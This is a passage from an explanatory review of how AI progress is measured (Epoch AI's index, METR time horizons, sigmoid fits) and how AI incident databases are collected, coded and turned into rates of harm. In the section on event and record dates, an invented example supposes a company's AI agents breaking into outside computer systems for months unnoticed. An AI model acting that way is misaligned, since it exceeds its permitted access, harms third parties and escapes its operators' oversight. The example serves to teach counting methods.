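At the average rate, an alarm is only 2.4 times as likely when the speed-up is real as when it isn't. An alarm would move someone who started at even odds to about 70%, while a sceptic who started at 20% would still think a speed-up less likely than not. The real result is slightly weaker evidence than an alarm because it fell short of the threshold. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

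The size of the speed-up also depends on which old model the measurement starts from. Epoch AI lists two versions of GPT-4, with scores of 126.2 for March 2023 and 121.9 for June. GPT-4 Turbo reached 127.6 in April 2024. The frontier was therefore gaining 1.3 points a year before the break if measured from the March version, or 6.9 if measured from the June version. Both rates are well below the later pace of 14 points a year, so some speed-up appears either way, but it is tenfold with the March version and twofold with the June version.

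### What changed in 2024

The break that Ho and colleagues found came five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are the obvious candidate for the cause. The method may have dated the break too early. A broken line whose two halves must meet can't show a sudden jump, so its steeper half has to start earlier to reach the higher level.

Suppose ordinary models gain 6 points a year and reasoning models gain 14, and that the first reasoning models also add a one-off jump of J points. If we extend the faster trend line backwards, it meets the slower one J/(14 − 6) years before the jump. With a jump of 3.3 points, the lines meet five months before the jump, in April 2024.

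A jump of that size is plausible. In Epoch AI's September data, the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-235B from July 2025 scores 5.7 points higher than the "Instruct" version released the same month. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scores only 1 point higher than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash from a month earlier.

Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because models without it sped up too.

| Record-setting non-reasoning model | Release | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
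|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 11 |

Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models is the average of one year in which scores barely rose and another in which they rose quickly. The small rise depends partly on GPT-4's starting score, which is uncertain. The quick rise, which doesn't depend on that score, was close to the pace of the reasoning models.

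This has at least two possible explanations. Epoch AI notes that several changes came at about the same time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation while a model works on an answer. Developers may have applied some of the new training methods to models that don't reason at length. The tests may also have changed, which would affect the measured pace of both groups.

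### Whether new tests created the bend

According to this second account, newer tasks separate models more sharply than older ones. When frontier models moved from the old tasks to the new ones, the same improvement in ability produced a larger measured gain, so steady progress looked like a speed-up.

The benchmarks' release dates fit this explanation. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out in April 2024 or later, and only one, GPQA Diamond, came out between November 2022 and March 2024. In the ECI's estimates, benchmarks released since 2024 also have steeper slopes, on average about 1.5 times those of older ones.

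Steeper benchmarks shouldn't by themselves change the ECI's trend, because the index estimates each benchmark's slope and allows for it. But they could if those estimates are too low. The fitting procedure penalises large values, which lowers the estimates for steep slopes. Without the penalty, the slopes of newer benchmarks are about twice those of older ones, instead of 1.5 times.

Suppose old benchmarks have a slope of 1, and a model's score on a new benchmark rises from 27% to 73%, a gain of 2 in log-odds. That gain counts as 1 unit of capability if the new benchmark's slope is 2, but 1.33 units if it is 1.5. By lowering the estimated slope from 2 to 1.5, the penalty could make progress on new benchmarks look a third faster than it was. Most of a 1.95-fold increase would remain after correcting for this.

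If the newer benchmarks also tilted the index towards multi-step reasoning, that would add to the effect, and correcting the slopes wouldn't remove it.

WeirdML V2 shows no speed-up, which also fits the measurement account. It is a single benchmark, so it doesn't join old tests to new ones, and its slope is unusually gentle. But Epoch AI suggests that its tight limits on attempts and tools could also explain the lack of a speed-up, because recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a real speed-up.

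METR's suite also joins two sets of tasks, the very short SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks. A long task resembles a chain of small steps that must all succeed, so a small gain in reliability at each step raises success on long tasks much more than on short ones. Suppose a model's chance of completing each step rises from 95% to 98%. Its success rate on one-step tasks rises by only 3 points, but on 20-step tasks it rises from 36% (0.95^20) to 67% (0.98^20). Once models have mastered the short tasks, further gains have to come from the long ones, where the same improvement in reliability raises the success rate more.

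METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives some support for this. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as passes, the model's fitted curve became steeper, as one would expect if short and long tasks need different slopes. But METR's own explanation, that the logistic curve fits occasional failures on trivial tasks badly, would also account for the steeper curve.

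METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows roughly how much new tasks can affect results. Its new task suite widened the measured gap between the same two models, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, by a factor of 1.7. But the doubling time between them fell only from 172 to 151 days, a small change compared with the bend in 2024.

Fithian found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models, which could also have made horizons grow faster for a while. If this were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed once the frontier passed 30 minutes, but the doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 was still only 113 days.

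It is not clear which account is right. The measurement effects we can quantify are too small to explain the whole bend, which favours a real speed-up on the kinds of task these series cover. But the effect of a tilt towards reasoning is harder to estimate and could be large. Some further tests would distinguish between the two accounts.

| Test | Expected if progress sped up | Expected if new tests created the bend |
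|---|---|---|
| Refit METR's trend since 2023 using only the longer tasks | The bend in 2024 remains | One straight line, at the faster pace |
| Run more models from 2023 and early 2024 on WeirdML V2, and allow tools and more attempts | A bend appears | The line stays straight |
| Refit the ECI without the penalty, using benchmarks with similar slopes and a fixed mix of skills | The bend keeps most of its size | The bend shrinks or disappears |
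| Add harder tasks to a suite and run the same models on both versions | Similar growth on old and new tasks | Faster growth on the new tasks |

The hardest part of these tests is getting useful scores for early models, because developers have withdrawn some of them and others would score close to zero on the newer tasks. The second test is probably the easiest to interpret, because it keeps the problems fixed and changes only the models and the limits.

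### The claim that growth is already slowing

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit a slowdown as well as they fit continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂).

Here, h is the horizon in minutes, d is the release date and γ is the curve's ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where σ equals one half and the curve has reached half its ceiling. Ge and colleagues estimated that this point fell on 6 June 2025. They fitted the curve to all 15 models and held none out to test it, but their estimate implies a strong prediction that the ceiling would be only twice the horizon on that date.

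We can estimate that ceiling from METR's old suite, which supplied the data. METR gives 94 minutes for o3, released on 16 April 2025, and 109 for Grok 4, released on 9 July. Linear interpolation gives a frontier of 103 minutes on 6 June, so the ceiling is about twice that, 206 minutes (3.4 hours). If the curve also passes through 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the fit, it gives 55 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 134 for GPT-5. METR measured 56 and 138, so this reconstruction should be close to the original over that period.

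The paper carries the date 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Later results therefore provide a real test.

| Model | Date | Reconstructed sigmoid | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 4.8 hours (old suite) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 8 May 2026, when METR added it | 3.3 hours | at least 16 hours |

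The last two estimates come from the new suite, which tends to give recent models longer horizons. The largest increase in METR's comparison was 55%, for GPT-5. Raising the ceiling by that much gives 5.3 hours, still far below both estimates. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 isn't decisive alone, since its 95% interval starts at 5 hours. But METR still gets more than 7 hours for it using only private tasks, and nearly 8 hours with the least favourable alternative curve. Together with the result for Claude Mythos Preview, this is strong evidence against the sigmoid with an inflection in June 2025.

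The ECI also shows no sign of a slowdown in the year after the supposed inflection. It rose steadily from August 2025 to June 2026, at about 15 points a year.

The sigmoid looked good on the original data partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured error. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. This measure counts a 5-minute error equally for every model, though it is trivial for GPT-5 and enormous for an early model. The reconstructed curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four seconds in March 2023, compared with 5.4 minutes on METR's old suite. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error by a given factor counts equally at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair.

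METR's other objection to S-shaped curves is that small changes in the data can lead to wildly different ceilings. For example, near the end of the old series, the horizon doubled every 126 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5. If the next point is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, the doubling time after GPT-5 lengthens to 319 days and growth appears to be slowing sharply. If the next point is Claude Opus 4.5, released five days later with 289 minutes, the doubling time shortens to 102 days. METR had published the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but the fit didn't include it.

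Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model, which the same results don't refute so directly. It multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. They prove that a product of several such curves can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. A smooth exponential trend could therefore consist of separate advances that each run out, and the trend would then continue only if developers kept finding new ones.

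This model stays close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Its forecasts for early 2026 were probably too low as well. The horizon would reach only 6.4 hours by July if it started at 173 minutes in November 2025 and doubled about every seven months, but Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February. The predicted plateau comes later, and METR's current task suite can't show whether it has arrived because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Testing that prediction requires longer tasks and models released after July 2026, along with results from enough older models on the same tasks to show whether the pace has changed.

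## Collecting and counting incident reports

An incident series starts from reports that other people made for their own reasons. Researchers can decide when to run a benchmark, but they can't decide when harm happens or whether anyone writes about it. They do choose which reports to accept, what counts as one incident and which date to give it.

### From event to entry

Before an event becomes a database entry, someone has to notice the harm and connect it to an AI system, and someone else, usually a journalist, has to publish an account. A volunteer or a program then submits the account to the database, where an editor or another program checks it against the definition of an incident, groups it with other reports of the same event and classifies it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a funnel,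 in which the losses at each step compound.

Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen in a year. People notice the harm and attribute it to AI in 40% of cases, journalists cover a quarter of those, and the database records half of what journalists cover, which leaves 50 entries. If journalists become more interested the next year and cover half of the attributed cases instead of a quarter, the database gets 100 entries from the same number of events.

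Some kinds of harm are also much more likely to be recorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a fatal autonomous vehicle crash, which a regulator investigates and newspapers report. Harm is much less likely to be recorded when a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to pursue the case, and the lender may replace the model before anyone has described the pattern.

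### Three collections compared

To start the AI Incident Database, a research assistant used two existing lists of links to choose keywords, then read the relevant results on the first three pages of Google. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore describes the collection as representative of "public incidents", not of all known incidents in the industry.

Since then it has relied on submissions, mostly from a small group. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that in May 2024, seven submitter names accounted for just over 70% of its 657 incidents. One of the seven was "Anonymous", which may stand for many people, but one editor had submitted 23%. If that editor had taken a year off, the count for that year could have dropped noticeably without any change in how many incidents occurred.

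The 2022 data show how much incident counts can depend on the work of a few people. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute a drop in reports that year to limited data collection, not to fewer incidents. Yet McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, reported that the number of incidents in the database had more than doubled during 2022, to slightly over 400. Both can be true if many of the new entries described events from earlier years. A database's growth is therefore a poor measure of growth in incidents.

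The OECD monitor replaces volunteers with software that scans 150,000 news sources. A language model labels the articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. In an example from the OECD, an event's label changes from incident to hazard because two of its three articles describe a hazard. Another language model writes the event's title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm.

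The MIT tracker takes all its events from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by cause, type of risk, severity and level of risk under EU law. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced a tool of this kind. Because the tracker and the database share the same events, a rise in both is only one piece of evidence.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
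|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Submissions, mostly news articles | Automatic scan of the news | AI Incident Database |
| What it includes | Alleged harm and near harm | Harm (incidents) and plausible future harm (hazards), with separate labels | Same entries |
| Duplicates | Editors group reports of the same event | Software groups articles within a rolling four-day window | Same grouping |
| Language models | Help some contributors find reports; editors decide | Label articles and write the details | Classify every entry |
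| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | No additional events |

The definitions differ in how strictly they define harm, as well as in how they treat near misses. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists the kinds of harm that count: injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of legal rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database doesn't define harm strictly. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), contributors are asked for a "plausible argument" that harm occurred.

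The four-day window is a problem because news about one event can continue for years. If a family sues a chatbot company in March over a death in January, the monitor may record the death and the lawsuit as two events, and a settlement the following year as a third. The AI Incident Database has human editors to prevent this, and Richards and colleagues found entries with as many as 58 reports.

### What 233 and 362 count

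The most widely used annual figures come from Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index. It gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. These are counts of entries in the AI Incident Database, not of victims, news articles or failures of AI systems. They include events in which the harm was only alleged or narrowly avoided.

The figures probably count incidents by when they happened, not when editors added them to the database. The database grew from 657 incidents in early May 2024 to 962 in March 2025, a rate of about 360 a year, which is far more than the 233 counted for 2024.

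Entries in an incident database can represent very different amounts of harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families, some of whom lost their children to foster care. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or count each family's case separately, and the harm has no clear start or end date. Popular chatbots pose the opposite problem, because they can make the same mistake for thousands of people. McGregor and colleagues proposed recording such repetitions as "variants" of a known incident instead of as new incidents.

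The OECD monitor's numbers are much higher. According to Stanford HAI, the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. That average is equivalent to about 3,900 a year, nearly 11 times the AI Incident Database's figure for 2025. Part of the difference comes from wider coverage, including news in other languages, and part from duplicates.

A category's share of incidents can fall even as its count rises. MIT reports that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose. This doesn't show that AI systems failed less often. If failures go from 40 of 100 incidents to 60 of 300, their share halves although their number rises by half. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares 14 themes by their share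 of media coverage, so a theme's falling share doesn't show that it received less coverage.

### How the unit changes the answer

Mengesha and colleagues show how much a count depends on its unit. They set out to count conversations in which a US user sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They searched both databases for 2024 and 2025 and made a separate estimate from usage data.

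| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Instances of harm in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | at least 5,000-fold |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | about 10-fold |
| Individual cases left after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Instances of harm in those cases | 1 | 4 | 4-fold |
| Estimated conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

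Of the 12 entries from 2025, six describe individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three describe safety tests in which researchers provoked harmful answers. The other three are composite entries, which describe a general pattern instead of one event. Two of these account for nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 instances. One covers an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covers chatbot characters apparently designed to promote harm.

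The growth in the second row therefore depends on two publications. If OpenAI had released a similar statistic about 2024, the growth would have looked much smaller. Leaving out composite entries isn't always right, because they may be the only evidence of harm that is common but private. But a count that adds them to individual cases shouldn't be read as a trend.

Removing duplicates and composite entries from the OECD monitor's 77 matches left three individual cases. One case in 2024 and three in 2025 are too few to say much about growth, whereas the raw matches would have suggested that the problem grew tenfold. Mengesha and colleagues report no trend if either year has fewer than three matches. That rule also excludes a trend based on the AI Incident Database, which had two matches in 2024.

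The last row counts a kind of harm that news reports rarely capture. Mengesha and colleagues combined OpenAI's figures on its users and its models' answers with estimates of the total number of chatbot users. Their estimate depends on strong assumptions, such as that people use other chatbots the same way they use ChatGPT. Even so, it suggests that the databases hold a tiny and unusual selection of such cases.

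A researcher can put off choosing a unit of counting by recording, for each entry, the number of separate events, low and high estimates of the number of people harmed, and whether the entry describes a single case, a test or a general pattern. Someone who later wants to count only deaths or only individual cases can then do so without rereading every entry.

### Event dates and record dates

Databases often list an incident under a date months after the harm began. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, measured this gap while merging the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the public archive AIAAIC. Where they knew both dates, the record date came a median of 117 days after the harm began. The gap was five days or less for a quarter of these incidents and 485 days or more for another quarter.

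Such gaps can change which event seems to have come first. Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies had mentioned a type of AI risk in their US securities filings before an incident of that type occurred. When they used record dates throughout, 106 more incidents seemed to follow such a warning, although the company had published the warning after the harm began.

Event dates can also be missing or imprecise. Allmendinger and colleagues knew when the harm began for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. When they knew only the year, they used January 1, so their counts for the first quarter of each year are too high. A researcher who plots months or quarters should leave out incidents dated only by year or spread them over the year.

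A sudden cluster of disclosures can mean that more events happened or that people started looking for them. Suppose a company's AI agents (models that can operate other software on their own) break into outside computer systems twice a month from January to July. Nobody notices until the end of July, when the company searches its logs and publishes what it finds.

| Month | Actual break-ins | By date of disclosure | By event date, logs kept since January | By event date, logs kept since May |
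|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| February | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| March | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| April | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| May | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| June | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| July | 2 | 14 | 2 | 2 |

The third column, which assumes complete logs, makes July look like the start of a crisis, but sorting the same cases by event date shows a steady rate. If the company keeps logs for only three months, though, even the event dates make the problem appear to begin in May. Sorting by event date corrects for delay, but it can't recover events from a period that nobody searched.

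The record should therefore include how each case came to light and which period the search covered. Finding no cases in February is evidence about that month only if the search had logs for it. It also helps to look separately at cases that victims or outsiders discovered. If those rose too, more events probably happened, unless the publicity had prompted victims to check their own systems. Repeating the search a few months later, with the same methods and reach, would give better evidence than either of these checks.

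### How reporting laws affect a series

The AI databases depend mainly on news reports because few laws require anyone to report AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe the main reporting duties as they stood in May 2026.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, once the rules for those systems apply | Serious incidents | National authorities |
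| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No public disclosure required |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No public disclosure required |

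They found no other jurisdiction with a duty specific to AI incidents. However, Paeth and colleagues had earlier described a Colorado law, passed in 2024, that required developers and deployers to report algorithmic discrimination. A list of reporting laws can therefore depend on what counts as an incident and on whether a law has taken effect. A time series needs the date the duty starts, which can be well after legislators act. In New York, they acted in 2025 on a law that starts in 2027.

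A new legal duty to report incidents raises the share of events that enter the record, so the count can jump even if the number of events stays the same. Suppose 1,000 events happen every year and 10% of them enter the record, so the count is 100. A new law then covers 200 of these events and raises their reporting rate to 80%. The count rises to 240, with 160 from the covered events and 80 from the rest. A straight line fitted to two years at 100 and two years at 240 rises by 56 incidents a year, although the number of events was the same in all four years.

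US crash reports show how many more events are recorded when companies are required to report them. Since 2021, the road-safety regulator has required certain companies to report specified crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or within 30 seconds afterwards. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. The 2024 figure is more than twice the number of incidents of all kinds in the AI Incident Database that year. Most of the reports concern property damage, which newspapers would often ignore, and two companies may report the same crash. Adding these reports to a series based on news would create a large jump in 2021.

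A duty to report can also change what a report means. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on the cybersecurity risks that companies disclose in their securities filings. These disclosures once had some connection with later breaches, but the connection weakened after US regulators issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose such risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. A rise in reports after a new AI law could similarly include many precautionary reports of minor events.

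The laws in the table may not produce a jump in the public databases, because the reports go to authorities that don't have to publish them. Mengesha and colleagues don't expect these laws to add much to public data. If a regulator does publish its reports, researchers should keep them as a separate series and mark the date the reporting duty began. They can still use the news-based series across that date if they leave out cases that became public only through the new reports.

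### Rules for coding incidents

Coding means assigning each incident to categories such as type of harm or the company involved. Allmendinger and colleagues wrote their rules, or codebook, before they started. Under one rule, coders must support every label with a word-for-word quotation from the sources, or enter "unknown" if there is none. The sheet below shows their coding of an event at Snapchat, with the last two rows added for counting.

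| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The chatbot My AI posted an unintelligible image to Snapchat's Stories |
| Start of harm | 15 August 2023 |
| Type of risk | Lack of robustness |
| Type of harm | Psychological: "which some Snapchat users found disconcerting" |
| Who suffered it | A group of people |
| Provider and deployer | Snap |
| Kind of entry | Single event |
| Number of people harmed | Several; exact number unknown |

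Written rules for duplicates are just as important. Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that shared an article or an identification number. They then compared similar records dated within 45 days of each other, using a language model to identify which ones described the same event. They kept uncertain matches separate because a missed duplicate is easier to correct later than a wrongly deleted incident. This choice probably makes the final count slightly too high.

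After screening and merging, 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents came only from the OECD monitor, which had listed 9,218 incidents earlier in 2026. Some of the monitor's other incidents were duplicates, some also appeared in the other two archives, and some didn't meet the requirement that harm had occurred.

Double coding means that a second coder labels some of the same incidents without seeing the first coder's answers. Simple agreement between the two can be misleading if a category is rare. Suppose each coder marks 10% of entries as relevant. They would agree on 82% by chance alone, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

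κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If the coders agree on 94% of entries and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Allmendinger and colleagues used two language models to code incidents, the second only on a fixed 10% sample. Agreement between the models, measured by kappa, was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk but as low as 0.66 for the organisation that had deployed the system. A trend in types of risk would therefore be more reliable than a ranking of deployers. Both models came from Anthropic and could make the same mistakes, so the comparison with a human coder on 100 incidents, which gave a kappa of 0.92, is a useful extra check.

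A classifier with high agreement can still produce a false trend. Suppose 20 relevant incidents happen every year, and a classifier finds them all but wrongly accepts 2% of the irrelevant entries. If the database grows from 500 entries a year to 5,000, the count rises from about 30 to about 120. For a rare category, a person should read every match, as Mengesha and colleagues did with the 77 matches from the OECD monitor.

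The last rule is to keep a dated copy of the data. The AI Incident Database publishes weekly copies, which makes this easy. The OECD monitor lets users download at most 100 results at a time, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so a researcher has to save and join many small files. Allmendinger and colleagues record the date of each copy, 1 September 2026 for the AI Incident Database and 8 September for the other two.

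If a language model coded the entries, the researcher should save the entries, the articles and the instructions, and record the exact version of the model. If the developer withdraws that model, its replacement may classify the same entries differently. The researcher then has to run the replacement on the old entries and keep both sets of labels before adding a new year to the series.

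## Turning incident counts into rates of harm

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI systems, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm enters the record. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, try to separate these factors with methods from epidemiology, where cases also come to light late or not at all. As a formula,

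recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting propensity.

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Reporting propensity is the chance that an event gets recorded if it happens. If people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot, one in 10,000 causes harm, and 2% of the harmful ones are recorded in a database, the database gets 20 entries.

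Growth factors multiply in the same way. The AI Incident Database's count grew by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025. If exposure doubled and reporting propensity rose by a fifth over the same period, harm per use changed by a factor of 1.55/(2 × 1.2), or 0.65, a fall of about 35%. The exposure and reporting figures are hypothetical, and other plausible values give different answers.

| Growth in exposure | Growth in reporting propensity | Implied change in harm per use |
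|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | none | −22% |
| 2-fold | 1.2-fold | −35% |
| 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold | −1% |
| 1.2-fold | none | +29% |

A researcher who knows only how much exposure grew can still work out how much reporting would have to change to reverse a conclusion. If exposure doubled, harm per use fell unless the share of incidents that get reported dropped by more than 22%. Such a drop would be surprising in a year of growing interest in AI, so the researcher could be fairly confident that harm per use fell, but not about how much.

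Underreporting doesn't affect the growth rate if the share of incidents recorded stays constant, but that share can change when the mix of harms changes. Suppose a database records 80% of deaths and 2% of minor financial losses. Deaths stay at 50 a year while losses rise from 1,000 to 2,000. The number of events nearly doubles, but the count rises only from 60 to 80. Calculating the growth rate separately for each type of harm is therefore safer.

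### Events that are still unreported

The counts for the latest months of an incident series are nearly always too low, because some events haven't yet reached the database. Nowcasting corrects for this by dividing each recent month's count by the share of events that are normally recorded that soon after they happen. In this invented example, the raw count halves although the number of events stays the same.

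| Month | Recorded by the end of August | Share normally recorded by then | Estimated events |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| June | 18 | 90% | 20 |
| July | 15 | 75% | 20 |
| August | 10 | 50% | 20 |

The shares have to come from events old enough for late reports to have arrived. Every August event in the table has a delay of less than a month, because events reported later are still missing. Including August when estimating the usual delay would make reporting look faster than it is and the correction too small. The delay should also end when the event enters the database, which can be some time after the first news article.

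Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents (those involving realistic fake images, video or audio) since 2021 came to light after a median of one day, and 97.7% did so within four months. They corrected the counts for the last four months, multiplying the newest by up to five. Such a large multiplier makes the estimate very unstable, since a single extra incident can raise it from 10 to 15.

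Reporting delays for self-driving cars are longer and vary more. Abraham and colleagues fitted a curve to them with a median of 17 days, but it implies that 18% of reports arrive more than six months after the event. They corrected the counts for only the last six months, so if the curve is right, the counts for somewhat older months are still incomplete.

### Choosing what to divide by

The next step is to divide the corrected count by a measure of exposure, such as users or conversations. The choice of measure can determine whether the rate rises or falls. Suppose a chatbot's users double in a year, each user has three times as many conversations, and harmful conversations triple. Harm per user has risen by half, while harm per conversation has fallen by half. A parent deciding whether a child should have an account may care more about harm per user, and an engineer testing a new safeguard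 may care more about harm per conversation.

The numerator and the denominator should also cover the same systems, places and dates. This is hard to do for AI because companies rarely publish usage data. Researchers often use a proxy instead, a quantity they hope rises and falls with exposure.

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users give a project a star to bookmark it or show approval. The researchers added up the stars of eight face-swapping and voice-cloning projects and gave each star a weight of

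2^(−age in months/24),

so a two-year-old star counts half as much as a new one. The index follows interest in the tools among people who use GitHub. It misses commercial deepfake services, and it can't tell whether someone who starred a project made one deepfake, thousands or none.

### Media attention and the count model

Journalists and database volunteers look harder for incidents when a topic is in the news. To allow for this, Abraham and colleagues added the volume of Google searches for "deepfake" to a statistical model of the monthly count:

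log(expected incidents) = b₀ + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × searches + log(exposure).

Here t is time, and the b's are numbers estimated from the data. Exposure has no coefficient of its own, so the model assumes that doubling exposure doubles the expected count. The two time terms allow the count to rise or fall for other reasons.

The estimated effect of attention was large but uncertain. A 24-point increase on the 100-point search index was associated with 88% more incidents (p = 0.121), with a 95% interval from 15% fewer to about four times as many.

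Incidents also cause some of the public attention to AI. In January 2024, for example, deepfakes of Taylor Swift drew widespread interest. If a real rise in harm leads people to search more, a model that adjusts for searches will remove part of that rise along with the reporting bias. Fitting the model with and without this adjustment shows roughly how much the results depend on it.

The model also needs an assumption about random scatter. In a Poisson model, which suits independent events, the variance equals the mean. A month with four expected incidents typically varies by about two either way. Incidents often come in clusters, though, as when one deepfake inspires imitations. A negative binomial model allows for this by setting

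variance = mean + α × mean².

With α at 0.5 and four expected incidents, the standard deviation is about 3.5. A Poisson model would underestimate this variation, so an analyst using one could mistake an ordinary cluster for a trend.

The deepfake data were too scattered for a Poisson model, so Abraham and colleagues used the negative binomial. An α of 0.5 fitted best among the values they tried, but they chose 1.5 because lower values left the data too smooth for their breakpoint search. That is a poor reason because it favours finding a break. However, they repeated the search with four values of α and still found a quiet period followed by an elevated one.

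### A test with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are among the few AI systems whose incident data can be checked against a more complete record. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. In April 2026, Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database.

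| Comparison, from January 2019 | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between monthly counts | 0.123 |
| Highest correlation with one series shifted by up to six months | 0.199 |
| Agreement on each month's phase (Cohen's kappa) | 0.062 |
| Breakpoints in the collision data also found in the incident data | 2 of 5 |

A correlation of 0.123 means that one series accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

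The kappa compares the phase labels, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", that the researchers assigned to each month of the incident data and the collision data by fixed rules. The labels matched in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. But the incident data had no events in 54% of months, and under the rules those months get a label that no month in the collision data received. Agreement therefore could not exceed 46%, so the low kappa partly reflects how few incidents the database contains.

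The match on two of the five breakpoints could also have arisen by chance. All the break dates in both series are multiples of five months apart, which suggests that the program considered only every fifth month. With about 15 possible dates, three chosen at random would match at least two of the five roughly one time in four. Abraham and colleagues also describe the comparison as covering 85 months ending in February 2025, but that period has only 74.

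The two sources also cover different events and places. The incident data include cases from outside California and cases that aren't collisions of test vehicles, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance features and a wildfire case involving a navigation app. The California reports include many minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. The test therefore shows that news-based counts can't substitute for collision counts, but it doesn't show how well the database records the events it is meant to cover.

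A fairer test would take only collisions of test vehicles in California and check whether each one has a matching entry in the database. This would also measure reporting propensity directly. If 30 of the state's 793 collision reports had a match, for example, the propensity would be about 4%.

Media attention can badly distort an incident count. The robotaxi company Cruise stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Yet incidents in the database rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to media coverage. They had left attention out of their self-driving model because they considered spikes in coverage too short to bias the data.

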